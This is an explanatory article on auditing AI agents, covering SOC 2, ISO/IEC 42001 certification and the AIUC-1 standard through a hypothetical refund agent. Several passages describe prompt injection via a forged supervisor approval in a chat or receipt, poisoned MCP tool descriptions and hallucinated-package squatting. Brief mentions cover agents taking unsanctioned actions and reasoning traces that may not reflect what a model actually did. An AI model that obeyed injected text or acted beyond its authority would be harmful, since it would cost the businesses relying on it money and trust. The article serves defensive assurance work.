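# Third-party auditing of AI agents: auditors, assurance standards and their roots in cybersecurity

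## How security audits work and who now audits AI

In a third-party audit of an AI agent, an outside firm examines the agent, or the company that sells it, and reports its findings to people deciding whether to rely on the agent. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions. These audits have been sold for only a year or two, but most of their methods come from the information-security audits that software companies have long bought to reassure their business customers. Many of the firms that do security audits now audit AI agents too.

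Suppose a retailer wants to put a vendor's customer-service agent on its website. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the refund policy covers the case and pays the refund. It looks up the order and pays the refund through tool calls, which are requests that another program, here the order database or the payment system, carries out. If the agent misreads the refund policy, it can send money by mistake, whereas a chatbot would only give the customer a wrong answer. A customer could also defraud the retailer through prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, the customer could type into the chat, or hide in an attached receipt, a line saying that a supervisor has approved a full refund, and the agent may obey it.

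The vendor says that its agent resists such tricks and keeps to the refund limits. The retailer can try the agent for a week, but it cannot read the source code or the logs of the agent's work for other customers. It also cannot find out which of the vendor's engineers can rewrite the agent's instructions without anyone else checking the change.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1, described the market similarly when it launched in July 2025. It said that companies feel pressure to deploy AI but do not know which tools to trust, or who will answer for a failure (Insurance Journal, 2025). AIUC has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the remedy. Still, the retailer's problem is clear without AIUC's account, and it is common among buyers of services that run on someone else's computers.

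### Audit, assurance and their neighbours

Sellers use several words for what the retailer might ask for, and the words do not promise the same thing.

A technical evaluation measures how a system behaves in tests. For example, a tester runs the refund agent through several hundred scripted conversations, some of them hostile, and counts the wrongful refunds. The vendor can do this itself. "Audit" is the broadest of these terms and covers any systematic examination of evidence against set criteria, whether the evidence is a policy document, a system setting or a test result. Assurance is narrower and means an independent party's evidence-based conclusion, addressed to others, on whether a claim or system meets stated criteria. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) places assurance a layer above testing, because testers produce evidence about the system and an independent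 practitioner then judges that evidence and gives an opinion that others can reasonably rely on.

An attestation is an assurance engagement in which an accountant reports an opinion or findings under professional standards. Certification is a statement that something met the requirements of a named standard at a given time. Accreditation is a higher body's recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. A vendor that calls itself "accredited" because it holds a certificate has confused certification with accreditation, and a buyer should ask what it means.

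Accountants have not settled the vocabulary for AI either. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware advises against the term "AI audit" because it can also mean a financial audit in which the auditor uses AI. Caseware calls its own product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in some places.

### The parties to an assurance engagement

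ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information, already provides general rules for this kind of work. Journal of Accountancy reported that American standard-setters based their own attestation rules on it. Brown, who writes for the audit firm BABL AI, identifies five roles in ISAE 3000, and they fit the refund agent case well.

The vendor is the responsible party because it owns the thing being examined. A measurer or evaluator, which may be the vendor's own staff or a specialist testing firm, applies the criteria to it. The engaging party commissions the work and is usually the vendor too, though it could be a regulator or a large customer. The practitioner is the independent professional who gives the conclusion. The retailer is the intended user, who relies on the report and often had no say in its scope.

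Every engagement also needs criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A practitioner therefore can't give an opinion on the claim "our agent is safe", but can give one on the claim that the agent never pays a refund above $200 without a human's approval, as measured by a stated set of tests. Recognized bodies supply ready-made criteria for financial accounts. For AI, Brown observes, practitioners mostly have to develop criteria for each engagement and then defend them as suitable.

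He bases this partly on the audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled those audits on ISAE 3000. By his account, the auditors handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a risk-management process, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because there were hardly any criteria for behaviour. Brown's firm had lobbied for the ISAE 3000 approach and has an interest in calling the framework a success. The complaint about missing criteria, if anything, goes against that interest, so it deserves more weight.

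Engagements also differ in how much work the practitioner does before reaching a conclusion. In a reasonable-assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to give a direct opinion on whether the claim is fairly stated in all material respects. In a limited-assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything suggesting that the claim is materially wrong. American accountants call a reasonable-assurance engagement, such as SOC 2, an examination. *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, on the section of the American rules that governs examinations, gives their aims as reasonable assurance and a written opinion.

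### A SOC 2 examination, step by step

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is a report on the controls of a service organization, a company that runs a system on its customers' behalf. A control is any arrangement that makes a bad outcome less likely, such as a rule that two engineers approve each code change or a monthly check of who holds passwords. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2 in 2011, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, to succeed an older report called SAS 70. Many buyers now require a SOC 2 report from the companies they do business with. Percipience (2026), which sells data software to insurers, noted when it obtained its first report that insurance carriers increasingly require one from their vendors.

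**Scope.** The vendor first decides what the accountant will examine. Under AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), an evaluation can cover a whole company, one division, a single function or a particular type of information. In practice, a SOC 2 examination usually covers one system or a few. The retailer therefore has to check that the report covers the refund agent, because a vendor may well have a report on its older help-desk software but none on its newer agent.

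The vendor also chooses among the five categories in that long title. The accounting firm Baker Tilly gives the AICPA's definitions of several of them. Security means protection against unauthorized access, unauthorized disclosure and damage. Availability means the system can be used when the company's objectives require it. Processing integrity means processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized. Confidentiality concerns information the company has committed to protect, and privacy concerns personal data from collection through to disposal. According to the consultancy Tevora, every examination includes security, and the vendor adds other categories to suit its service, its commitments and its customers' needs. Percipience's report covered security, availability and confidentiality. The data company Precisely (2026) added privacy to an existing programme in July 2026. The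 vendor may leave out processing integrity, although it is probably the most important category for the retailer, since a wrongful refund is a transaction that nobody properly authorized.

The Trust Services Criteria describe outcomes without prescribing how to achieve them. AICPA's *Mapping* (2023) explains that an evaluator uses them to judge whether controls give reasonable assurance of meeting the objectives management has set for the system. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which are suggestions about what to consider. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company need not address every one, and that the company and auditor decide together whether the controls materially meet the criterion. This flexibility is sensible for a standard that has to fit both a payroll service and a cloud host, but it means two vendors can each hold a clean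 report after promising their customers quite different things.

**Description and assertion.** Management then writes a description of the system, following a separate set of description criteria. Since the end of 2018, the description has had to disclose significant system incidents from the period under examination (Plante Moran, *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports*, 2019). Management also signs a written assertion. In the fuller type of report, management asserts that the description matches the system as the company built and ran it, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they worked throughout the period (table, *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022).

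According to a footnote to that table, when a vendor depends on another supplier, management may either include the supplier's controls in the description or carve them out. This matters for AI because most companies that sell agents rent the underlying model instead of training it. A vendor could therefore carve out the company whose model makes the refund decisions, and the retailer would learn this only by reading the description.

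A Type I report covers the design of controls at one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period. According to arc42, that period is at least three months and typically six to twelve. A Type I report suits a young company that needs something to show its first large customers, but a well-designed control would pass even if staff had ignored it all year.

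For a Type II report, the accountant tests whether each control operated, usually by checking a sample of instances. Suppose the vendor requires a second engineer to approve every change to the agent's instructions. The accountant obtains a list of all the changes in the period, say 400, picks perhaps 25, and looks for a record of approval for each. A change without approval is an exception. The accountant lists it in the report beside the relevant test, and management may add an explanation.

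If 10% of the changes went through without approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them only about 7% of the time. If the share was 2%, or eight changes in the year, the sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The method is therefore good at detecting a control that people routinely skip and poor at detecting rare lapses, which is acceptable for most office procedures. It is much less clear whether the method suits an agent, whose answers vary from one run to the next. According to Brown, the profession has yet to settle how many runs would make a sufficient sample.

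The accountant decides whether the exceptions in a SOC 2 report are serious enough that a criterion was not met. If not, the opinion is unqualified, even though the report lists exceptions. If one area fails, the accountant can give a qualified opinion, which approves everything except that area. If the failures are more widespread, the opinion is adverse, and if there is too little evidence, the accountant declines to give one. A vendor can have a SOC 2 report with any of these outcomes, so a buyer who asks only whether the vendor "has a SOC 2" does not learn which outcome applies.

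The Type II report contains the description, the assertion, the opinion, and the accountant's tests with their results. Its use is restricted to the vendor and others who know enough about the system to read it properly, including customers and prospective customers. SOC 3 is a report on the same subject for the general public. The opinion page is the first thing to look for. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes an auditor who opened a supplier's "SOC 2" with a client and found a document the supplier had put together itself, with a system description, a list of controls and a statement from management, but no accountant's opinion.

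In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 reports, open for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026), and in November it proposed changes to the description criteria (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG expects the revision to add or strengthen considerations for AI, and advises auditors meanwhile to consider model reliability, bias and explainability where a client's service uses AI. Until new criteria take effect, a SOC 2 report on an AI vendor rests on criteria from 2017 and points of focus from 2022, neither of which was written with refund-paying agents in mind.

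### ISO certification and the chain above the certifier

The other document that vendors commonly show buyers is a certificate that they meet a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The auditors examine a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and reviews that an organization uses to manage a particular subject. ISO/IEC 27001 sets the requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, does the same for AI.

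The organization sets a scope, assesses its risks, and writes a statement of applicability, in which it explains why it adopted or omitted each of the standard's reference controls. Auditors from a certification body then visit in two stages. At stage 1 they read the documents and judge whether the organization is ready. At stage 2 they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents prescribe. They record any departure from a requirement as a nonconformity, and the organization must correct any major nonconformity before it can receive a certificate. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a full reassessment at the end.

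The certificate gives the buyer less detail than a SOC 2 report. It names the organization, the standard and the scope, but the auditors' detailed findings usually stay with the client. The buyer therefore cannot see which tests the auditors ran, and relies more on the certifier having done the job properly.

ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the English and Welsh accountancy institute, lists what ISO/IEC 42001 covers: policies and processes, roles and responsibilities, risk management, and evaluation and monitoring. From a vendor's certificate, the retailer could fairly conclude that someone at the vendor assesses AI risks on a schedule and that managers look at the results, but very little about whether the agent would pay out on a forged note from a supervisor. Brown makes the same point with a hiring model. A company can have excellent governance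 documents and still deploy a model with biased outputs, and an audit of the management system will not catch it. He does not think this makes the standard useless, only that it assesses the organization, and he seems right.

Because so much depends on the certifier, ISO's scheme also provides for checks on certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of any body that certifies management systems, and for how it conducts audits. A national accreditation body then checks certifiers against those rules. This is commonly the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) in Britain. For example, ANAB had already accredited the accounting firm Aprio to certify companies to ISO/IEC 27001, and extended the accreditation to ISO/IEC 42001 with effect from 24 April 2026 (Aprio, 2026). If the refund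 agent's vendor held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Aprio, the retailer would know that Aprio had examined the vendor under that standard and that ANAB had examined Aprio under ISO/IEC 17021.

General rules for certifiers do not ensure that an auditor understands AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, fills that gap by setting requirements for the skills, independence, confidentiality and working process of bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001. ICAEW says that one person rarely has the necessary mix of technical, auditing, legal and ethical knowledge. BSI (2025), the British national standards body, presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers and pointed out that AI developers supply many of Britain's AI assurance services. BSI also sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, so it has a commercial interest in warning about unchecked competitors, but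 the concern about developers checking AI is reasonable. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, cautions that ISO/IEC 42006 covers one specific kind of audit and is sometimes mistaken for a standard on AI audits in general.

SOC 2 has no accreditation body of this sort. It relies instead on the accountant's licence, the profession's ethics rules and periodic review by other accountants. Doubts about how well these safeguards work have grown enough that the AICPA has given its peer reviewers guidance on SOC 2 risks, as *Journal of Accountancy* reported. Critics such as RISCPoint, in *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), call many SOC 2 reports worthless.

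### Who supplies the work

The retailer may come across four kinds of organization in this market, and they do different jobs.

Accounting firms and certification bodies examine vendors and sign the result. Several have moved from security into AI with much the same staff and clients. Schellman, an established security assessor, was the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that also does SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 work, gained provisional status in the summer of 2026. It then carried out a "witness audit", a real engagement observed by AIUC, of the customer-service platform Cresta, whose business resembles that of the refund agent's vendor. Full accreditation followed in November. Sensiba makes the usual distinction that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organization, while AIUC-1 concerns individual agents and combines an auditor's review of code, configuration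 and logs with adversarial tests.

Big Four accounting firms both sell AI assurance and undergo it. EY has extended its SOC reports and other attestation services to cover an AI system from development to retirement, its assurance technology chief Richard Jackson told the *Journal of Accountancy*. Deloitte sells both advice on AI controls and assurance over them, according to Help Net Security's *Deloitte strengthens AI governance to support trusted enterprise adoption*. KPMG obtained AIUC-1 certification for its own agent platform, aIQ Capture, in August 2026 after more than 900 technical tests (KPMG, 2026).

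Owners of standards write the criteria that these firms apply. AIUC launched publicly with $15 million in seed money, and Fortune (2025) reported that its backers included Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. AIUC has more roles in the chain of trust than ISO, which writes standards but leaves accreditation to bodies such as ANAB. AIUC writes AIUC-1, accredits the auditors who use it and runs the adversarial tests itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for cloud services. The AICPA has matched that catalogue to the Trust Services Criteria in a crosswalk, a table that pairs the two sets of requirements so that a company can use the same evidence for both.

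These two groups have begun to merge their products. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Journal of Accountancy described it as being in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined, but the site is a guide for professionals and has no part in the scheme, so the AICPA's final terms may differ. If that description is right, the retailer could one day receive a single package covering both the vendor's security controls and the agent's behaviour.

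Testing specialists measure what models do. METR, a research non-profit, studies how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people who build or use it. Irregular, a security company, tests how capable models are at attacking computer systems and how well they withstand attack. Much of their work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These specialists usually act as what ISAE 3000 calls measurers or evaluators. Their reports need not contain an opinion under any professional standard, but may still be better evidence of a model's behaviour than documents that contain one.

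Government institutes also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the institute concentrates on security risks and does not provide assurance across the whole supply chain. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither institute checks agents for the businesses that deploy them, such as a retailer that uses an agent to handle refunds.

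The division of labour leaves a gap in skills. Brown finds that the people best able to test an AI system often have little training in assurance, and that trained assurance practitioners often cannot test one. The UK government heard that firms there struggle to hire people with the full range of skills and rely on in-house training. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no UKAS-accredited organization issued them at the time of the roadmap. Limited access is another obstacle. Some assurance providers may be able to examine a model's inner workings while others receive only documents, and clients often withhold information for commercial reasons.

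Demand for outside AI audits seems real, though most of the evidence comes from firms that sell them. A February 2025 BSI survey found that 63% of senior leaders would trust AI tools more if an outside organization had validated them. Deloitte reports that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years and that 21% have a mature way of governing them.

The UK government's roadmap of 3 September 2025 counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees, and estimates that they contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024. It projects more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption come down, which would require growth of roughly 30% a year for eleven years. The department that made the projection is also responsible for promoting the industry. The totals cover more than independent auditing. The roadmap includes companies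 that assure their own systems among those doing assurance, and it describes third-party firms as a relatively small portion of the market, so independent auditing contributes much less than £1 billion.

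## How AIUC-1 turns security frameworks into controls for agents

### What a SOC 2 examination misses in an agent

The retailer would learn a good deal from a SOC 2 examination about the people around the refund agent, such as who can log in to the live system and who approved each change. These checks suit ordinary software because its behaviour follows from its code. If the right people approved the code and nobody has tampered with it, the program will handle tomorrow's refund request much as it handled today's.

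An agent chooses its actions at run time, partly based on text that strangers wrote. Suppose a customer's receipt contains a forged approval and the agent pays a $900 refund. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The agent used its own valid credential and a payment tool that the vendor had authorized it to use. The system logged the payment, and nobody changed the code. An accountant who sampled access rights, code changes and alerts for that month could well find no exception.

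Older injection attacks have a dependable remedy. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and programmers prevent this by sending their own command and the customer's text to the database separately. A language model receives its instructions and the customer's text as one sequence, and developers have no equally dependable way to keep the two apart inside the model. A vendor therefore has to assume that some injected instructions will get through, and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

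The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1 and has a stake in the case for it, contrasts agents with static models. It says a developer can correct a static model's mistake in the next round of training, whereas an agent's wrong action may set off others in connected systems. This contrast is a little overstated, since a static model that wrongly rejects loan applicants does harm before anyone retrains it. But the difference still matters to the retailer, because a refund is hard to recover once the agent has paid it.

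The Trust Services Criteria are broad enough for an auditor to apply them to the agent. The change management criteria can cover changes to the agent's written instructions and model as well as its code. The access criteria can cover the agent's own credentials, and the monitoring criteria can cover unusual patterns of tool calls. The processing integrity criteria can cover wrongful refunds if the vendor has chosen that category.

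How much of this happens depends on the vendor and its auditor. One vendor may put its agent's instructions under change control, so the auditor samples edits to them as well as to code. Another may let support staff rewrite the instructions whenever a complaint comes in, and describe a change process that covers only code. Both can receive an unqualified opinion, and neither report has to include a test that tries to trick the agent. Without a common minimum for agents, the retailer has to read each report closely to find out which kind of vendor it has.

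### Where AIUC-1 came from and what it contains

AIUC published AIUC-1 in 2025 to supply that minimum. According to the notes to KPMG's announcement of its own certificate, AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. AIUC also runs a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies. They often decide whether their company may buy an agent, so AIUC has a ready audience for its certificates.

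Some contributors to the standard also sell agents. An unofficial wiki page, *AIUC-1*, lists the voice-AI company ElevenLabs as both a technical contributor and a company certified under the standard. Companies often help write standards they later have to meet, because they know the technology, but a buyer should know about the overlap.

AIUC attached a complete copy of the requirements and controls in the 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The text has 53 numbered requirements in six domains, but AIUC has retired two of these requirements, leaving 51.

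A requirement states what the vendor must achieve. Under D003, for example, the vendor must restrict unsafe tool calls. Controls are the specific measures that achieve it, and each is numbered under its requirement, as in D003.1. AIUC sorts the measures under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". The live requirements list 118 "shoulds" and 66 "mays", but AIUC's control numbers do not always match these entries one for one, so its own total may differ.

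| Domain | Live requirements | "Shoulds" | "Mays" | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | 13 | 14 | Keep customers' data apart; limit what the agent can read |
| B. Security | 10 | 25 | 17 | Test against hostile inputs; authenticate callers |
| C. Safety | 12 | 29 | 12 | Prevent harmful and out-of-scope outputs |
| D. Reliability | 4 | 11 | 3 | Prevent hallucinations; restrict unsafe tool calls |
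| E. Accountability | 15 | 38 | 18 | Name who approves changes; plan for failures; keep logs |
| F. Society | 2 | 2 | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons |

AIUC-1's wording may mislead readers used to ISO standards. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, whereas AIUC-1 uses "should" for its core measures and "may" for supplements that the vendor can leave out.

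Whole requirements can be optional too. AIUC describes four as optional: C007 (flagging high-risk outputs for human review), C009 (letting users intervene), E013 (a quality management system) and E017 (documents explaining the system). It treats C008, on monitoring across risk categories, as something a vendor selects. What applies also depends on the agent's capabilities, its architecture and where the vendor deploys it. The refund agent writes no software, so the requirement on secure code would barely apply to it. Two certified agents may therefore have met rather different sets of controls.

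The evidence varies with the control. For A001, on the use of customers' input data, the auditor reads a policy and checks that the system deletes data on schedule. For D003.1, the auditor looks at how the vendor configured the tools. Other controls require records, such as change approvals or logs of the agent's activity, and six requirements call for adversarial or third-party tests at least quarterly. Reviewing running code is important because a vendor can write a good policy on tool use and never build the check that enforces it.

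Some controls depend on the developer or supplier of the underlying model. The only "should" under F001, on misuse for cyberattacks, is a set of test results from the model's developer. F002 does the same for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is practical, because a vendor that uses another company's model can hardly run weapons tests itself, but it means the evidence in the society domain is only as good as the frontier developer's testing. The main measure against copyright infringement, in A007, is likewise to document the protections that the model's supplier offers, such as a promise to cover legal claims.

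### Security controls, old and new

Much of AIUC-1 would be familiar to anyone who has been through a SOC 2 examination. B007 limits administrative privileges and has the vendor review access at least quarterly. B008 includes encryption of data in transit, E005 covers the security of stored data, and E006 has the vendor assess its suppliers and keep records of the assessment. Under E001, the vendor names someone to lead the response to a breach and decides in advance whom to notify. An auditor can test all of these controls with SOC 2 methods.

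Other requirements apply an old idea to something that ordinary software lacks. E004 requires change management, and the changes that need approval include switching models, materially rewriting the agent's instructions, and adding or removing a guardrail. AIUC gives a 10% shift in performance on the vendor's tests as an example of a material change. Under E004, the vendor whose support staff rewrite the agent's instructions at will would have to name an approver for any material rewrite and record each approval.

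Several other extensions concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 as a shared format for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A program called an MCP server provides a list of tools, with a name, a plain-language description and the expected inputs for each. The agent's software passes this list to the model. When the model produces a request for a tool, the software sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result as text for the model to read. The retailer's order database and payment system could each be connected through such a server.

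Attackers could exploit this arrangement in at least two ways. First, someone who can reach the payment server might call its tools directly, without going through the agent. B008 addresses this with caller authentication. The server could, for example, accept only requests that carry a valid token under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another. Second, because the model reads tool descriptions, whoever controls a server can insert an instruction into a description after the vendor has approved it. B006 and D003 both include restricting the agent to approved servers, but approval offers little protection if the server changes afterwards. AIUC-1 lists monitoring for such changes only as a "may" under B006.

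The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has moved closer to ordinary web security. Enterprise AI World's *The Agentic AI Foundation Updates Core Features of the Model Context Protocol* describes a release that supports OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related standard for establishing identity, and lets companies run MCP servers like other web services. This should help auditors, since security assessors already know how to check whether a web service rejects an expired token.

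AIUC-1 gives less weight to agent identity than some security agencies do. In August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim guidance after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the guidance calls for a unique identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, tamper-proof logs and the ability to halt an agent immediately. In AIUC-1, unique agent identities and tamper-evident logs are both optional ("may") controls. Stopping an agent appears as an example in the failure plans, but the requirement to let users pause or stop one is also optional.

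AIUC's advice to the FSB was stricter than its standard. Among other outcomes, it proposed that financial firms give every agent a unique, attributable identity and have a tested way for staff to pause an agent or revoke its access. Banks may well need tighter controls than retailers, but a retailer that cares about these points has to ask whether the vendor selected the relevant controls, because a certificate does not imply that it did.

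The requirements with no real precedent in security auditing mostly concern the agent's outputs. D001 deals with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Its measures include checking facts, flagging uncertain answers and citing sources. If the refund agent quotes the policy passage it relies on, a customer or clerk can check whether the passage supports the answer. C004 covers out-of-scope outputs. If a customer asks the refund agent whether a vitamin supplement is safe to take with heart medicine, the agent should decline and say what it can help with. C003 covers harmful outputs, including offensive language, bias and deception.

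B010 applies to agents that write code. A common weakness in such code is a reference to a software package that does not exist, because the model made up a plausible name. An attacker can register a malicious package under that name and wait for someone to install it. AIUC suggests confirming that a package exists before the agent includes it. This check will catch a made-up name, but not once an attacker has registered it. AIUC also suggests guidance against a related trick, in which packages have names that imitate well-known ones.

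The standard sets no pass mark for most of this, such as a maximum number of false statements or harmful answers. Under C001, the vendor writes its own risk taxonomy, a list of the ways its agent could cause harm with a severity for each, and sets thresholds for human review. The taxonomy shapes much of the testing. AIUC-1 gives vendors a common list of subjects, which SOC 2 lacks for agents, but like SOC 2, it leaves them some freedom to decide what counts as good enough. Whether that freedom does any harm depends heavily on how testers run and score the tests.

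### The refund agent under D003 and D004

AIUC used a refund agent as a hypothetical example in its advice to the FSB. The risk is that the agent pays an unauthorized refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, and only within the authority and transaction limits for its identity and task. Four controls under D003 and one under D004 cover this objective. AIUC's example gives no figures, so the figures below are illustrative.

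D003.1 concerns which tools the agent can call and with what inputs. The vendor might allow it to look up an order and issue a refund, but block it from changing a customer's bank details or creating gift cards. Before any refund goes out, the software would check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation, that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that the money will return to the original card. Given the forged receipt, the agent may still request a $900 refund, but the payment system will reject it if the customer's order came to $60.

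The effectiveness of this check depends heavily on where the vendor puts it. If it is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never refund more than the purchase price", the model may follow the forged receipt instead. If it is ordinary code between the agent and the payment system, no wording on the receipt can affect it. The control covers validation of inputs before execution but does not specify where it should happen, so an auditor should look at the code as well as the instructions.

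D003.2 adds rate limits and transaction caps. Suppose the vendor caps each refund at $200. If the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and someone publishes a trick that always gets a refund on expensive orders, the vendor could still lose up to $400,000 a day. A second cap of $5,000 on total daily refunds would limit the loss to that amount, but it would delay legitimate refunds once the agent reaches it. The auditor can read both settings directly, so this is one of the easier controls to verify.

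D003.3 covers records of tool calls. A useful record would show the time, the tool, the inputs, the result and any refusal by the payment system. Refusals are worth keeping because a run of rejected $900 requests suggests that someone is probing the agent. An auditor could also compare the log with the payment processor's records. If the processor shows a refund that the log doesn't, the log is incomplete.

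To find out why the agent made a request, an investigator would also want the customer's messages and the receipt, which fall under the general logging requirement, E015. Some models display reasoning as they work, but AIUC warned the FSB that this reasoning may not reflect the steps the model took, and recommended relying on inputs, tool calls, permissions and results. The optional part of E015 lists reasoning traces among the things a vendor might log, and a buyer should treat them as a supplement to the rest of the record.

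D003.4, human approval for sensitive actions, is optional (a "may" control). A vendor that selects it could send every refund above $200 to a clerk. Otherwise, the vendor must either refuse those refunds or let the agent pay them without approval. The safeguard depends on the clerk's attention. A clerk who sees several hundred requests in an afternoon, each with a summary written by the agent, could miss a forged approval as easily as the agent could. To check a request, the clerk needs the order record and the original receipt.

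Under D004.1, an outside tester tries at least once every three months to make the agent take unauthorized actions, read restricted data or make decisions beyond its intended scope. The forged receipt would be one of many such attempts. Unlike the other controls, this test can provide evidence that the settings work together when someone is trying to get around them. In AIUC's example, the report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. The organization that deploys the agent then decides whether to accept that risk.

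These controls do more to limit losses than to make the agent's judgments correct. Suppose a customer asks for $150 back on a jacket a week after the return period ended, and the agent misreads the policy and pays. The tool is approved, the order and card match, and the amount is under both caps, so D003.1 and D003.2 would let the refund through, and the log would record it as a normal transaction. A tester might catch the mistake under D004.1 if the test scenarios include late returns, or under D002, on hallucinations, if the agent stated the policy wrongly. The retailer would be wise to ask for scenarios based on its own refund policy, including honest customers with awkward cases, because a test that includes only attacks may miss such errors.

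### The threat lists behind the controls

Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors and holds an AIUC-1 certificate, says that the standard puts four existing frameworks into practice. Two of them, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are about how organizations manage AI. The other two, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for large language models, are the main sources of the threats to agents that the standard covers.

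MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is modelled on MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue for ordinary networks and groups techniques by the attacker's goal, from reconnaissance to the final damage. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes short lists of the most serious risks in a given kind of software. Its list for applications built on language models includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. OWASP has since published a separate list for agents.

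Turning a threat into a control means asking what the vendor could do to make the attack less likely or less damaging, and what evidence would show that the vendor has done it. Excessive agency leads to the limits on tools in B006 and D003. Prompt injection leads to B001, B002 and B005, which cover testing, detection and filtering. ATLAS describes attackers who copy a model's behaviour by sending it very large numbers of queries, and B004 addresses this with rate limits and simulated attacks.

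Controls based on attackers' methods can keep useful information from buyers. ATLAS includes techniques in which an attacker studies what a company has published about its systems, so B003 has vendors limit public disclosure of model architectures, training data, configurations and performance metrics. A retailer comparing two refund agents would want those performance figures. AIUC-1 also has a requirement for documents that explain the system, E017, but it is optional. Vendors can still show the figures to serious buyers in confidence, and the retailer should ask for them.

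Threat lists help an auditor notice omissions. If a vendor's risk taxonomy doesn't cover text hidden in uploaded files, for instance, the auditor can point to a recognized list that does. But finding out how often an attack succeeds against a particular agent, or how much a given filter reduces the chance, requires testing the agent.

### What a crosswalk proves

AIUC publishes crosswalks between AIUC-1 and other frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and the European Union's AI Act. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author favours adding agent controls to existing programmes over replacing them, reports that every AIUC-1 requirement maps to an existing standard and that AIUC-1 fills the gaps where those standards do not mention agents. Both claims can be true only if some of the matches are loose. For example, a general clause about testing AI systems can match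 AIUC-1's requirement D004 without obliging anyone to hire an outside tester every quarter to attack the agent's tools.

Even a loose match between frameworks saves work, because a vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show an AIUC-1 auditor much of the same evidence, such as its risk assessment. Fieldguide already had that certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report when it obtained its AIUC-1 certification. Sensiba, which audits against both standards, finds the overlap mostly in governance and data security. The savings are smaller for the agent-specific parts. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) says the broader frameworks help but do not provide technical testing on their own. Drata sells compliance software for all of these frameworks, so it benefits when customers adopt another, but its description of ISO/IEC 42001 fits what the standard covers.

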